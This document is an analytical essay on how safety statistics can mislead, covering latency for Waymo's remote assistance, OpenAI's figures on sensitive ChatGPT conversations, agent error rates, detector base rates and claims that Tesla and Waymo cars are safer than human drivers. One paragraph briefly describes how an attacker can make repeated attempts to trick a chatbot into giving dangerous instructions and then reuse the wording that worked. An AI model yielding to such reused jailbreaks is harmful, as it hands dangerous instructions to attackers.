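For remote assistance, distances can mislead as badly as the blink comparison. The car keeps steering and braking for itself while it waits for an answer, but "The car travels 145 meters before help arrives" suggests that nobody is driving. The car may not even be moving, since Motional reports that its cars typically ask for help while stationary or at very low speed. A distance is informative only if something depends on the answer arriving before the car has traveled that far.

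Waymo told Markey that physical distance matters much less than network distance, noting that its US centers have the same latency despite being more than 1,000 miles apart. Markey's office replied that the overseas centers' latency is two-thirds higher, which undermines the claim. Markey's office has the better case on this narrow point. Light in optical fiber covers about 200 kilometers per millisecond, and Manila is some 11,000 kilometers from San Francisco, so distance alone accounts for at least 55 of the extra 100 milliseconds.

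But "two-thirds higher" describes only a small part of the exchange. If a request answered from Michigan takes five seconds, the same request answered from the Philippines takes about 5.2 seconds, or 4 percent longer. The extra fifth of a second is a weak reason to object to overseas assistants, though there may be good ones, such as training or accountability.

### Advice and control

Waymo's main defense is that latency hardly matters to safety, because its assistants never drive. According to Waymo, a car requests advice when a situation is ambiguous, sometimes even when it could confidently proceed. It keeps driving while it waits, and the vast majority of requests resolve themselves before a human answers. When advice arrives, the car checks it against its sensor data and can reject it. In one of Waymo's examples, a car waited to take a suggested route because a cyclist was about to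 cross that route. Waymo adds that it doesn't rely on assistants to avoid collisions.

If this is right, slow advice usually delays the car, which stays in control throughout. Zoox made the same argument about old video, saying its robotaxi would not act on guidance that "conflicts with reality". Most of the evidence comes from the companies, although TÜV SÜD, a certification organization, audited Waymo's program in 2025 and examined whether the work met the industry's definition of remote assistance.

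A collision in Santa Monica, California, fits Waymo's account. According to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, a Waymo car traveling at 17 mph braked but hit a student on foot, causing minor injuries. An assistant in Michigan then called 911 and later directed the car to the curb. The car braked on its own, so a faster connection to Michigan would not have prevented the collision.

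The defense has limits. Waymo has built a tool for cars that stop in a lane beside the shoulder of a high-speed road. A specially trained employee can prompt the car to move forward at 2 mph until it is out of the way. Waymo had never used the tool outside training when it wrote to Markey, but the company evidently foresees cars stopping where waiting is dangerous. There, the full response time would matter far more than the 150 milliseconds.

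Markey's position moved somewhat toward Waymo's. In his February letter, he argued that it can be hard in practice to tell operating a car from giving it specific directives. By March 31, in a letter urging federal road-safety regulators to investigate, the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026) accepted that remote assistants are "not inherently unsafe" and may be an important backup. The Office of Representative Buddy Carter (2026) was less careful, asking the Transportation Department to investigate Waymo's use of "remote vehicle operators" in the Philippines, a phrase most people would take to mean drivers.

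The February letter also compared remote assistants with aircraft dispatchers, who hold a federal license and decide on a flight's route and altitude jointly with the captain. Ryan McNamara, a former Navy pilot and the Waymo vice president who signed the company's reply, rejected the analogy, pointing out that dispatchers monitor a flight from start to finish, while a Waymo assistant answers one car's question, usually within seconds, and moves on to another car. Aurora did compare its specialists to dispatchers, but to the ones who advise human truck drivers.

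McNamara is right that the work is different, but Markey argued that people who influence a vehicle's safety from far away should have to meet some standard. That could be true even of someone who does it for five seconds at a time. The analogy weakens Markey's other claims more. A dispatcher doesn't fly the plane, so if remote assistants are like dispatchers, evidence about people steering cars by video has little relevance to them.

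Miller (2026), in *Waymo's Remote Assistance Isn't Scandalous*, offers two more comparisons, air traffic control and phoning a friend on a television quiz show. Like the dispatcher, air traffic control is a poor match because controllers follow an aircraft continuously and pilots normally have to obey them. Phoning a friend is a better match because the contestant asks only when unsure and remains responsible for the answer. The comparison also reminds people that the friend may be wrong.

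### The senator's 300 milliseconds

Markey also used a comparison for latency. The February letter warned that latency as small as 300 milliseconds "can reduce driving performance". By the end of March, the claim was that 300 milliseconds "can make remote driving dangerous". Both versions cite the same 2019 experiment.

Neumeier's doctoral thesis, *Enabling Teleoperated Driving in Everyday's Traffic Scenarios* (2023), reprints the 2019 paper and describes the experiment in detail. Twenty-eight licensed drivers used a steering wheel and pedals in a simulator. The researchers added a delay of 0, 150 or 300 milliseconds in each direction, so the longest added round-trip delay was 600 milliseconds. The equipment added another 67 milliseconds.

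The effect depended on the task. When people had to weave between pylons, their median speed fell from 20 kilometers an hour with no added delay to 18 with the shorter delay and 15 with the longer one. They also left the lane significantly more often with the longer delay. On a simple winding road, the shorter delay made little difference but the longer one made driving worse. In a slow parking task, neither delay had a significant effect. Neumeier concluded that a round trip below 300 milliseconds should be good enough for trained operators, and called the results "first tendencies".

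The 300 milliseconds comes from a study of people steering by video, which Waymo's assistants don't do. The study measured speed, steering and lane-keeping on roads without traffic, which are only indirect measures of danger. Markey's office did acknowledge, in the next sentence, that no research had established what latency would make remote assistance dangerous. It then suggested that May Mobility's worst case of 500 milliseconds, and perhaps Zoox's 333, might be too slow for a dangerous situation. That suggestion seems to assume that the assistant is driving.

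Markey's office also made a mistake that favors the companies. It compared Neumeier's 300-millisecond limit, which is for a round trip, with one-way delays. Doubling Waymo's medians gives about 300 milliseconds for its US centers, which would slightly exceed Neumeier's limit, and about 500 for the Philippines, which would far exceed it. Markey would therefore have understated the problem if Waymo's assistants did drive the cars.

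A delay reported as "300 milliseconds" may be only part of the total delay. In a newer simulator study, *Driving Through the Network* (Trautmannsheimer, Azab and Diermeyer, 2026), 25 people drove remotely with 100 or 300 milliseconds of added delay. The equipment already took about 413 milliseconds to show drivers the effect of turning the wheel, so those with 300 milliseconds added faced a total delay of about 700. They corrected their steering more often than drivers with 100 milliseconds added, but did not drive significantly slower. They crashed 2.3 times as often, but crashes were rare and the 95 percent confidence interval runs from 0.7 to 7.6 times, so the true effect could be anything from a modest decrease in crashes to a large increase. These results are too uncertain to set a safety threshold, even for remote driving.

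### When the advice is wrong

On the morning of January 12, 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin, Texas, came upon a school bus that had stopped on the other side of the road to pick up children. According to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the bus's red lights were flashing and its stop arms were extended, which meant traffic in both directions had to stop. The Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop. Its system then sent a remote assistant the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus illegally, but nobody was hurt.

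Markey's office cited the case in its report and asked whether the assistant had a US driver's license and whether a high-latency connection had supplied outdated information. The NTSB had already answered part of this by reporting that the assistant was in Novi, Michigan, which was one of the US centers with the lower median latency.

Old video could explain the wrong answer, but it would have to be very old. Three cars passed the bus after the Waymo stopped, and a fourth passed before the assistant answered. The bus was stationary throughout, so a picture taken a quarter of a second earlier, or even a few seconds earlier, would probably have shown much the same scene. The assistant may have misread the picture, had a poor view of the bus, or misunderstood the question. The NTSB has not determined the cause, but whatever it was, a faster connection would not have corrected the answer.

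The case also exposes a weakness in Waymo's defense that is unrelated to latency. A car can reject advice that conflicts with its sensor data, as it did with the cyclist. In Austin, the car requested help because it was uncertain what its sensors were detecting, so it had little basis for rejecting the reply. This check is likely to be weakest when cars most need help. To judge the risk, a regulator would want to know how often assistants give wrong answers and how often cars act on them. Outsiders can't estimate either rate because all seven companies refused to disclose even how often assistants step in.

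Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* reported another illegal pass in Austin, on March 25. The NTSB's account of the January case was still marked preliminary in September 2026. Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months, so it is unlikely before 2027.

When Markey published the companies' replies, no federal standard limited the latency of remote assistance. His office announced that he would introduce a bill to set one and to regulate assistants' location and qualifications. A limit on transmission delay would have made no difference in Austin. A limit on the time from request to answer might be worth having for cars stuck in dangerous places, but it could also push assistants to answer before looking properly.

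### Rewriting the claim

Waymo could have written an honest version using only what it told Markey:

> When one of our cars asks a remote assistant for advice, the answer takes seconds on average. Most of that is the time a person needs to look and reply. Sending a message one way typically takes about 0.15 seconds for our US centers and 0.25 seconds for those in the Philippines. The car keeps driving itself while it waits, and can reject the advice. We have not published our slowest times or how often the advice is wrong.

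The second sentence is an inference from Waymo's figures, and the company could easily check it. The revision leaves out the blink because most people already understand "0.15 seconds", and the comparison didn't help them judge whether the advice would come in time. It also puts the whole exchange first, because that is what Markey was trying to find out about.

A company would be reluctant to publish the last sentence of the rewrite, and the best way to remove it would be to supply the numbers. Waymo probably has them, since it wrote in its letter to Markey that it assesses assistants on "correctness and handling time". It could replace "a matter of seconds" with the average response time and the time within which 99 percent of answers arrive, and add the number of wrong answers per thousand and how many of those the cars acted on.

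## Putting error rates into everyday terms

A company can report the same error rate as a percentage, as "1 in 700" or as a number of people, or it can report only how much the rate has fallen. People draw different conclusions from each form. In its announcement *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), OpenAI estimated that 0.15 percent of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week have conversations with "explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent". It also reported that an update had cut unsatisfactory responses in sensitive conversations by 65 to 80 percent.

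### A small share of 800 million people

ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time, according to the Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress*, so 0.15 percent is about 1.2 million people. But OpenAI calls the percentage an initial estimate and warns that small differences in measurement can change it a lot because what it measures is so rare. If OpenAI's software wrongly flagged 1 in every 1,000 users who had shown no sign of suicidal planning, those mistakes would account for about 0.1 percent of all users, or two-thirds of the reported figure. OpenAI may have corrected for such mistakes, but the announcement gives no error rate for the software.

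OpenAI also estimated that 0.05 percent of messages contain signs of suicidal thinking. This is a share of messages rather than users, and it includes implicit signs as well as explicit ones, so it can't be compared directly with the 0.15 percent figure for users. Multiplying 1.2 million by 52 wouldn't give a yearly total, since many of the same people may return each week. Adding OpenAI's separate figures for psychosis or mania (0.07 percent of users) and emotional attachment to ChatGPT (0.15 percent) would count some people twice.

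A count is more useful than a percentage for deciding how many staff or crisis counselors to provide. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that can't keep up with the disturbing content in millions of messages. A percentage alone wouldn't show how much work the group faces, though it is better for showing how common these conversations are among users. *A Taxonomy of Non-honesty in Public Health Communication* makes the same distinction about a British health service page, which said that breast screening saves around 1,300 lives a year. That figure may help officials compare screening programs, but it doesn't help a woman work out her own chance of benefiting.

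Neither form shows whether ChatGPT makes people suicidal. Any service with 800 million users will have many in distress, even if the service is harmless or helpful. To find out, researchers would at least need the rate among similar people who don't use ChatGPT.

It would be more useful to know how many of these conversations ChatGPT handled badly, but OpenAI didn't publish that number. It did report that the new model fell short of its guidelines in 9 percent of test conversations about suicide and self-harm. OpenAI chose those conversations because they were likely to produce bad responses, and it warns that the error rates don't represent ordinary use. A critic therefore can't take 9 percent of 1.2 million and conclude that ChatGPT fails 108,000 suicidal people a week.

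### Reductions without a starting rate

"65 percent fewer" is a relative reduction. In every 1,000 sensitive conversations, it could mean that bad responses fell from 200 to 70, or from 2 to 0.7. OpenAI gave no starting rate for everyday use, so readers can't tell which example is closer. Readers also need a starting rate to interpret any claim that a new model produces "40 percent fewer" false statements or is "half as likely" to comply with a dangerous request.

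OpenAI did publish scores for its test conversations from before and after the update. The table shows these scores as failure rates, alongside the other reductions in the announcement.

| Topic | Failures on the test, before and after | Reduction on the test | Reduction in everyday use | Reduction according to clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar | 73% to 8% | 89% | 65% | 39% |
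| Suicide and self-harm | 23% to 9% | 61% | 65% | 52% |
| Emotional reliance on AI | 50% to 3% | 94% | 80% | 42% |

An advertiser could choose any figure from 39 to 94 percent. Some of the spread arises because the clinicians compared the new model with GPT-4o, an older model, while the other columns compare it with an earlier version of GPT-5. The clinicians also reached the same verdict on a response only 71 to 77 percent of the time. An advertiser could even describe a single row in several ways. For suicide and self-harm, the advertiser could say that failures fell by 61 percent, that they fell by 14 percentage points, or that satisfactory responses rose by 18 percent.

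Relative reductions impress people more than the underlying rates do, and expertise seems to offer little protection. I.M. Matters' *Risk framing alters perception of benefit* (2011) reports a study in which doctors and patients judged a new drug. Among doctors, 94 percent rated the drug as more effective when shown the relative reduction in deaths, compared with 68 percent when shown the death rates themselves and 70 percent when given the fullest information. Patients gave very similar answers. *How Difference Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format, Part 2* (Benda, Zikmund-Fisher and colleagues, 2025) reviews research on the public and rates the evidence for this effect as strong, although the rating for perceived effectiveness rests on only two findings.

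An even larger gap appears in *Presenting the improved possibility for staying well might be better*. Sixty-eight percent of general practitioners said they would take medication to cut their risk of cardiovascular death over ten years by 50 percent. Only 18 percent of another group said they would take it to raise their chance of avoiding such a death from 98 to 99 percent, which is the same benefit. However, the second question not only gave two rates instead of a relative change but also described survival instead of death. In the study that I.M. Matters reported, switching from death rates to survival rates alone lowered the share of impressed doctors from 68 to 52 percent. So the missing starting rate probably explains only part of the gap.

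Small absolute changes in an error rate can matter when there are many conversations. If the rate of bad responses falls from 2 to 0.7 per 1,000 conversations, there will be 1.3 million fewer of them in a billion conversations. But if the number of sensitive conversations nearly triples over the same period, the number of bad responses will stay about the same despite the 65 percent lower rate. A critic who says that failures have "doubled" should also give the starting rate, since a rise from one in a million to two in a million is a doubling.

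### Small risks that repeat

An AI agent may take hundreds of actions to finish one job. If each action fails with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one failure in *n* actions is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. At a failure rate of 0.1 percent per action, that chance is about 10 percent over 100 actions and 63 percent over 1,000. "99.9 percent reliable" is therefore a poor description of an agent that has to get 1,000 actions right in a row.

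The calculation depends on knowing what the rate is counted over. OpenAI estimated that its latest models "maintained over 95% reliability" in long conversations, without specifying whether it was counting conversations or responses. If 95 percent of conversations go well from start to finish, 1 in 20 contains a failure. If 95 percent of individual responses are satisfactory and failures are independent, a conversation with 50 responses has a 92 percent chance of containing at least one bad one. (These were also deliberately difficult conversations, so ordinary ones should go better.)

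Failures are seldom independent. Suppose an agent makes mistakes only with files from one old accounting program, which turn up in 1 percent of its jobs, and gets a tenth of its actions wrong in those jobs. Its average failure rate is still 0.1 percent. But only about 1 percent of its 1,000-action jobs contain any failure, compared to 63 percent if failures were independent, and each affected job contains about 100 failures. Copies of the same model also share its flaws, so if every customer switched to the old program, all their agents would start failing together.

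An average is even less useful when someone is trying to cause failures. If a chatbot gives dangerous instructions in response to 0.1 percent of varied attempts to trick it, an attacker who makes 1,000 attempts has a good chance of succeeding at least once. The attacker can then reuse the successful wording and share it with others. For anyone who uses that wording, the failure rate may be close to 100 percent.

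The total also overstates the danger if an agent can notice and undo its mistakes. One misspelled file name in a thousand actions is less serious than one deleted database. Almost any risk becomes nearly certain over a long enough period, so a critic can make a safe system sound dangerous by choosing a long one. The total should cover the number of actions relevant to the decision, such as one job for a customer or a year's work for an insurer.

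### What a perfect score can show

Suppose a company tests its agent 1,000 times and sees no failures. The true failure rate could still be above zero. If it were 0.3 percent, the company would have about a 5 percent chance of seeing no failures in 1,000 tests, and a higher rate would make that chance smaller. Statisticians usually use 5 percent as the cutoff, so they would say with 95 percent confidence that the rate is no higher than 0.3 percent.

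The general version, called the rule of three, is that after *n* tests without a failure, the upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/*n* at 95% confidence. This limit is the value of *p* that solves (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05. Taking natural logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3, and ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p* when *p* is small, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*. To show that failures are rarer than one in a million, a company would need about three million tests without a failure.

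An agent with a failure rate at the upper limit of 0.3 percent would have a 95 percent chance of failing at least once in its next 1,000 actions. So an agent with a perfect score on 1,000 tests may still fail often on long jobs. But the true rate may be far lower than the limit, so a critic who says "this agent fails three times in every thousand" is making a claim the tests don't support.

The rule also assumes that the tests are independent, that they resemble real use, and that the company would notice a failure. If the 1,000 tests are 100 slight variations on each of ten requests, they may provide little more evidence than ten tests, and ten tests without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of about a quarter.

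### A 99 percent accurate detector

Companies use automated detectors to find dangerous conversations. Suppose a detector catches 99 percent of them (its sensitivity) and wrongly flags 1 percent of harmless ones (its false-alarm rate). A company could fairly advertise it as "99 percent accurate", and buyers might assume that 99 percent of its flags are right.

The share of a detector's flags that are right depends on the base rate, which here is the share of conversations that are dangerous. Suppose a detector flags 99 percent of dangerous conversations and 1 percent of harmless ones. If 1 in 10,000 conversations is dangerous, a million conversations include 100 dangerous ones and 999,900 harmless ones. The detector flags 99 of the dangerous ones and 9,999 of the harmless ones, so only 99 of its 10,098 flags are right, or about 1 in 100. At a base rate of 0.15 percent, OpenAI's figure for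 users with signs of suicidal planning, about 1 flag in 8 would be right. OpenAI recognizes the problem in a footnote, which compares its own detection system to a medical test for a disease that affects 1 person in 10,000.

"Accuracy" can also mean the share of all conversations that a detector classifies correctly. By that definition, a detector that never flags anything would be 99.99 percent accurate in this example, because 9,999 conversations in 10,000 are harmless.

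Describing the detector as "wrong 99 times out of 100" would be just as misleading. It narrows a million conversations to about 10,000 and keeps 99 of the 100 dangerous ones, which makes it a very good first filter. Its 9,999 false alarms do little harm if a flag makes the chatbot display a crisis line's number, but a great deal of harm if it sends the police to someone's home. A second check with the same error rates would raise the share of correct flags to about half if its mistakes were independent of the first check's, but it would add almost nothing if it misread the same jokes and song lyrics.

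### Counting people instead of multiplying percentages

The calculation above used natural frequencies. Gigerenzer (2011), a psychologist who introduced the term with Ulrich Hoffrage, defines a natural frequency as a count of cases in which two things are true, such as patients who have a disease and also test positive. Rewriting "1 percent" as "1 in 100" doesn't produce a natural frequency. Gigerenzer blames confusion over the definition for contradictory advice to doctors.

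*Why Can Only 24% Solve Bayesian Reasoning Problems in Natural Frequencies* (Weber, Binder and Krauss, 2018) uses a standard problem about heroin addiction as an example. In percentages, 0.01 percent of people are addicted, and all of them have fresh needle marks, as do 0.19 percent of everyone else. The problem is to find the chance that someone with fresh needle marks is addicted. In natural frequencies, 10 people in 100,000 are addicted, and all 10 have needle marks, as do 190 of the other 99,990. This makes it much easier to see that the answer is 10 out of 200, or 5 percent.

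*The Use of Visualizations to Improve Bayesian Reasoning* reports that people in Gigerenzer and Hoffrage's original 1995 study solved 48 percent of Bayesian reasoning problems when they saw natural frequencies and 22 percent when they saw probabilities. Weber and colleagues cite a later meta-analysis by McDowell and Jacobs that found lower averages, 24 percent with natural frequencies and 4 percent with probabilities. Diagrams can help. In *Natural frequency trees improve diagnostic efficiency in Bayesian reasoning*, natural frequencies raised the share of correct answers from 6 to 42 percent, and drawing them as a branching tree raised it to 60 percent.

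Pighin, Gonzalez and colleagues (2016), in *Natural Frequencies Do Not Foster Public Understanding of Medical Test Results*, argued that natural frequencies help at most one-fifth of patients and other users of health services. Only one study had found a substantial benefit for such people. Pighin and colleagues repeated it online and attributed the benefit to how the original researchers had scored the answers. McDowell, Galesic and Gigerenzer replied that the critics had relied on a single problem and a crude scoring rule of their own, which gave credit for known errors. They applied that rule to 21 other data sets, and 19 did not support the critics' result.

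Gigerenzer has an obvious stake in this dispute, but the reply makes a good case that the critics' scoring was unsound. The two sides also disagree less than it seems. Natural frequencies raise the share of correct answers from 4 to 24 percent, so one more participant in five gets the answer right, but most still get it wrong. Weber and colleagues found that many participants converted the frequencies back into probabilities and then got stuck, perhaps because they had learned to do such problems that way at school.

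Someone writing about a detector should therefore use natural frequencies and also do the final division. A careful reader can understand "of every 10,098 conversations it flags, 99 are dangerous", but "about 1 flag in 100 is right" leaves nothing to calculate.

### "1 in X" and the size of the denominator

It is tempting to turn OpenAI's 0.15 percent into "1 in 667 users", but this may make the risk seem larger. *The 1-in-X effect on the subjective assessment of medical probabilities* reports seven experiments in which people judged a chance such as 1 in 200 to be bigger than the identical 5 in 1,000. Ancker, Benda and colleagues (2025), in *How Point (Single-Probability) Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format, Part 2*, counted 16 findings that showed this effect and 6 that didn't, and rated the evidence as strong. (Even specialists can slip with these formats. The review's table of advice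 illustrates the effect by comparing a 1 in 10 chance with "a 1% chance".)

In *Communicating personalized risks from COVID-19*, giving a risk as "1 in X" instead of a percentage raised people's perception of it by 30 points, while "X in 100" and "X in 1,000" raised it by 11 and 13 points. The two smaller effects are less certain because Ancker and colleagues, whose literature search ended in 2020, had found no significant difference between percentages and rates such as 10 in 100 in the most comparable studies. The COVID-19 researchers also suspected that the "1 in X" effect weakens as risks approach 0.1 percent, which is close to OpenAI's figure and higher than many failure rates for AI systems.

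Denominator neglect is the tendency to pay too much attention to the number of cases and too little to the number they came from. *Cognitive Reflection, Decision Biases, and Response Times* describes a well-known experiment by Denes-Raj and Epstein in which most people preferred an 8 in 100 chance of winning to a better 1 in 10 chance, apparently because eight winning balls looked better than one. Pighin et al. (2023) point out that this bias works in the opposite direction from the "1 in X" effect. That may be because researchers usually find denominator neglect by having people choose between two chances side by side, and the "1 in X" effect by having them judge one chance alone.

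People may not prefer 8 in 100 when something is at stake. In *The Ratio Bias Phenomenon*, Lefebvre, Vieider and Villeval (2011) found that the preference disappeared once they controlled for question order and gave participants a strong enough financial incentive. They also found no bias when each person saw only one version, which is closer to how most readers encounter a statistic. Ancker and colleagues judged the nine findings on changing denominators too inconsistent to support any conclusion.

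Raw counts can mislead readers when two groups differ in size. *Using Visual Aids to Improve Communication of Risks about Health* describes an experiment in which participants were told that 5 of 100 treated patients died, compared with 80 of 800 untreated patients. The treatment halved the death rate, from 10 to 5 percent, but 71 percent of participants with poor number skills and 25 percent of those with good skills overestimated the benefit, presumably because 5 is so much smaller than 80. A reader could make the same mistake with two chatbots if one had 5 reported incidents among 100,000 users and the other had 80 among 800,000. The second has sixteen times as many reported incidents but only twice the rate.

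Rates are easier to compare when they share a denominator. Benda, Zikmund-Fisher and colleagues (2025), in *How Difference Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format, Part 1*, found strong evidence that people calculate differences more easily from rates per 100 or per 1,000 than from percentages or "1 in X". To compare "1 in 667" with "1 in 1,400", a reader has to remember that the larger number is the smaller risk and then divide, whereas 15 and 7 in 10,000 only need subtracting. However, one large experiment in the same review found percentages easier for questions about differences, so a table of percentages is at most a minor fault.

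### A fuller version of OpenAI's claim

OpenAI published enough to write a much more informative claim about suicide and self-harm than "65 percent fewer". The version below assumes the test contained exactly 1,000 conversations, although OpenAI said only "more than 1,000". It leaves out the 65 percent reduction because OpenAI didn't publish the starting rate in everyday use. The confidence intervals allow for chance in how the test conversations were selected, but not for mistakes by the software that graded the responses.

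> We estimate that 15 in every 10,000 people who use ChatGPT in a given week, or about 1.2 million of 800 million, have a conversation with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. We tested our new model on 1,000 difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, using software to grade its responses. The new model fell short of our guidelines in 90 of them (95 percent confidence interval, 7 to 11 percent). The previous model fell short in 230 (20 to 26 percent). We chose conversations likely to cause failures, so these rates don't measure how often ChatGPT fails people in everyday use.

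## Claiming that a machine is several times safer than a human driver

At a US Senate commerce committee hearing on self-driving cars on February 4, 2026, Tesla and Waymo both claimed that their systems were several times safer than human drivers. For Tesla, Moravy (2026), in *Testimony of Lars Moravy*, wrote that cars using its Full Self-Driving (Supervised) software (FSD) travel an average of 5.1 million miles before a major collision, against a US average of 699,000, and called this a "seven-fold improvement". FSD steers and brakes while a human driver watches the road and remains responsible. For Waymo, Peña (2026), in *Written Testimony*, reported 10 times fewer crashes causing serious injury or death, and 5 times fewer causing any injury, than human drivers would have over the same mileage in the same cities, road types and conditions.

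Both claims use the human crash rate, the number of crashes human drivers have per mile, as their baseline. This rate varies widely with the place and the kind of crash. Waymo estimates that human drivers are in 1.95 injury crashes per million miles on city streets in Phoenix and 6.71 in San Francisco. A robotaxi with the same crash rate in both cities would therefore seem more than three times as safe, relative to human drivers, in San Francisco as in Phoenix.

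### Tesla's sevenfold claim

Tesla counts a collision as major only if it sets off an airbag or another single-use restraint. For its US average, Tesla counts crashes after which a vehicle was towed away, many of which never set off an airbag. Reuters (2026) published an investigation of this mismatch in May and noted that the federal data Tesla used also covered airbag crashes, so Tesla could have compared like with like. Marco Benedetti, a former government statistician now at the University of Michigan, made that comparison for Tesla's older claim that cars using FSD or the simpler Autopilot system went ten times as far between crashes as the average driver. He found that they went about three times as far. If the sevenfold claim shrank in the same proportion, the multiple would be a little over two.

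The mix of roads also favors Tesla in this comparison. About 63 percent of FSD's North American miles in 2025 were on highways, where crashes are rarer. According to Koopman's *New Tesla FSD safety data*, Tesla's safety report puts the US average at one major collision every 1.5 million miles on highways and every 505,000 miles elsewhere. At those rates, an average driver with FSD's mix of roads would go about 870,000 miles between major collisions instead of 699,000. That correction alone reduces the sevenfold advantage to just under sixfold. Tesla's safety report gives separate figures for highways, but Moravy gave the Senate only the combined ones.

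The average Tesla is also newer than the average US vehicle (4.1 years old versus 12.8), and most manufacturers added automatic emergency braking and similar features in the years between. Koopman, an engineering professor at Carnegie Mellon University, told Reuters that Tesla's comparison was like boasting, "My jet airplane is faster than your World War II bomber."

It is hard to say how much the age of the cars matters. In Tesla's data, old Teslas without these features have two to three times as many major collisions per mile as newer ones when people drive both by hand. But *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes an insurance study that suggests a much smaller effect. Waymo's cars had 92 percent fewer bodily-injury claims than human-driven cars in general and 90 percent fewer than the newest human-driven cars,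 so the newest human-driven cars had only about a fifth fewer claims than human-driven cars in general. Neither measure is ideal, since early Teslas may have unusual owners and liability claims leave out many crashes. Still, Koopman's description of any new car as "dramatically safer" than a 12-year-old one may be too strong.

The most serious mismatch is that Tesla's figure measures the software and a human driver together. If FSD heads toward a parked truck and the driver swerves in time, the miles count in FSD's favor and no crash counts against it. The driver also decides when to use the software, and drivers tend to avoid such systems in complicated traffic. Tesla's figures don't show how many crashes drivers prevent, so they don't support Moravy's statement to the senators that fully autonomous cars, which have no driver to step in, "will only further these compelling safety statistics".

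Tesla attributes a crash to FSD if the software was on at any point in the five seconds before the crash. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) requires a crash to be reported if the software was on at any point in the 30 seconds before it. Koopman also points out that a crash can destroy the equipment that reports it, and knows of several fatal crashes for which Tesla says it never received data.

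Of the 11 traffic-safety researchers who reviewed Tesla's method for Reuters, 10 called the results misleading marketing. Koopman concluded that a fair comparison might or might not show FSD to be more dangerous than driving without it, and he also recommends an analysis by Noah Goodall. In a June letter published by Senator Markey's office (2026), Senators Markey and Blumenthal asked NHTSA whether it had ever checked Tesla's claims. The letter takes its criticisms largely from Reuters and Koopman, so it isn't independent evidence against Tesla. Its most useful proposal is that NHTSA should make companies report how many miles their vehicles drive, because claims about crash rates can't be checked using crash counts alone.

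### The same record against a closer comparator

Tesla's *Article 39*, a page of evidence meant to win approval for FSD in Europe, makes a much better comparison. It compares FSD with people manually driving Teslas with modern safety features on the same class of road, and uses the same definition of a major collision for both. The table shows North American results for January to October 2025, with the reductions converted into multiples.

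| Road class | FSD, major collisions per million miles | Driving by hand | Reduction | Multiple (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highways | 0.118 | 0.213 | 45% | 1.8 (1.5 to 2.2) |
| Main through roads | 0.144 | 0.459 | 69% | 3.2 (2.2 to 4.6) |
| Busy urban streets | 0.383 | 0.760 | 50% | 2.0 (1.7 to 2.3) |
| Local streets | 0.597 | 0.999 | 40% | 1.7 (1.3 to 2.2) |

Altogether, FSD had 382 major collisions in 1.9 billion miles, or one every 5 million miles, almost exactly the figure Moravy gave the Senate. Teslas driven by hand had one every 2 million miles, a rate 2.5 times as high, but a larger share of their driving was on city streets. If they had driven FSD's mix of roads at their own crash rates, they would have had about 752 collisions over the same distance, 2.0 times as many as FSD. FSD's record, described as "seven-fold" better than the average American's, is therefore about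 twice as good as that of people driving modern Teslas by hand.

Even the twofold difference may not be due to the software. Tesla acknowledges that it couldn't adjust for traffic, weather, time of day or route difficulty, and that drivers' choices about when to use FSD could affect the results. It describes the results as associations rather than proof of cause, a warning the senators were not given.

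Tesla didn't respond to Reuters' questions, but it defends its methods in its own documents. It argues that its oldest cars fairly represent the average vehicle on the road, which is about as old, and that five seconds allows for the time a driver needs to notice a hazard and take over. The second point has some merit, since a crash 25 seconds after the driver takes over may have nothing to do with FSD. Tesla could show how much the window matters by publishing both counts.

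Moravy also told the Senate that FSD achieved its record in the broadest range of driving conditions, and that the insurer Lemonade had cut its per-mile rates by about 50 percent when FSD is on. A broad range of conditions doesn't correct for how much of the driving happens in each, as the highway figures show. The discount is better evidence, because Lemonade loses money if it has misjudged the risk. However, halving the price fits a twofold difference in risk much better than a sevenfold one.

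### "Four times worse"

Tesla's critics have made the same kind of mistake. In February 2026, *By Tesla's own math, it reveals that its robotaxis are 4x worse* (Gioino, 2026) applied Tesla's statistics to the company's small robotaxi service in Austin. *Elon Musk's biggest bet hits a pothole* (Grzelewski, 2026) gives the calculation, which comes from the news site Electrek. The robotaxis had 14 crashes in roughly 800,000 miles, or one every 57,000 miles, while Tesla's figure for the average American is one minor collision every 229,000 miles.

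But the 14 crashes included one in which a car backed into a pole or tree at 1 mph and another in which a car backed into a fixed object at 2 mph. Tesla counts a minor collision only if the car's speed changes by at least 5 mph. Electrek therefore used a lower threshold for counting crashes by robotaxis than by human drivers, the reverse of what Tesla did when it compared FSD with human drivers.

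With 14 crashes, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from one crash every 34,000 miles to one every 105,000, so bad luck alone is unlikely to explain the gap with Tesla's figure for human drivers. The definition of a crash could explain it, though, because the robotaxis' record would be statistically compatible with that figure if seven of the 14 were too slight to count. Outsiders can't easily check how serious the crashes were because Tesla redacts the details in its federal reports. The robotaxis might also crash more often than the headline rate if they drove unsupervised, since many had human safety monitors who may have prevented crashes.

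### How Waymo builds its human crash rate

Waymo starts with police-reported crashes and estimated total mileage in the counties where it operates. It counts only passenger vehicles on the kinds of road its robotaxis use, leaving out freeways. Because crash rates differ between neighborhoods, it gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most.

Waymo's comparison with human drivers also has to account for crashes that people never report to the police. A federal study estimated that 32 percent of injury crashes go unreported, so Waymo divides the police-reported figure by 0.68, which raises it by almost half. This is reasonable, because companies running driverless cars must report even minor injuries, but a national estimate may not suit every city. Without the correction, Waymo's 82 percent reduction in injury crashes would be about 74 percent. Waymo doesn't adjust the human rates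 for serious injuries or airbag crashes, which probably makes its own record look slightly worse than it should.

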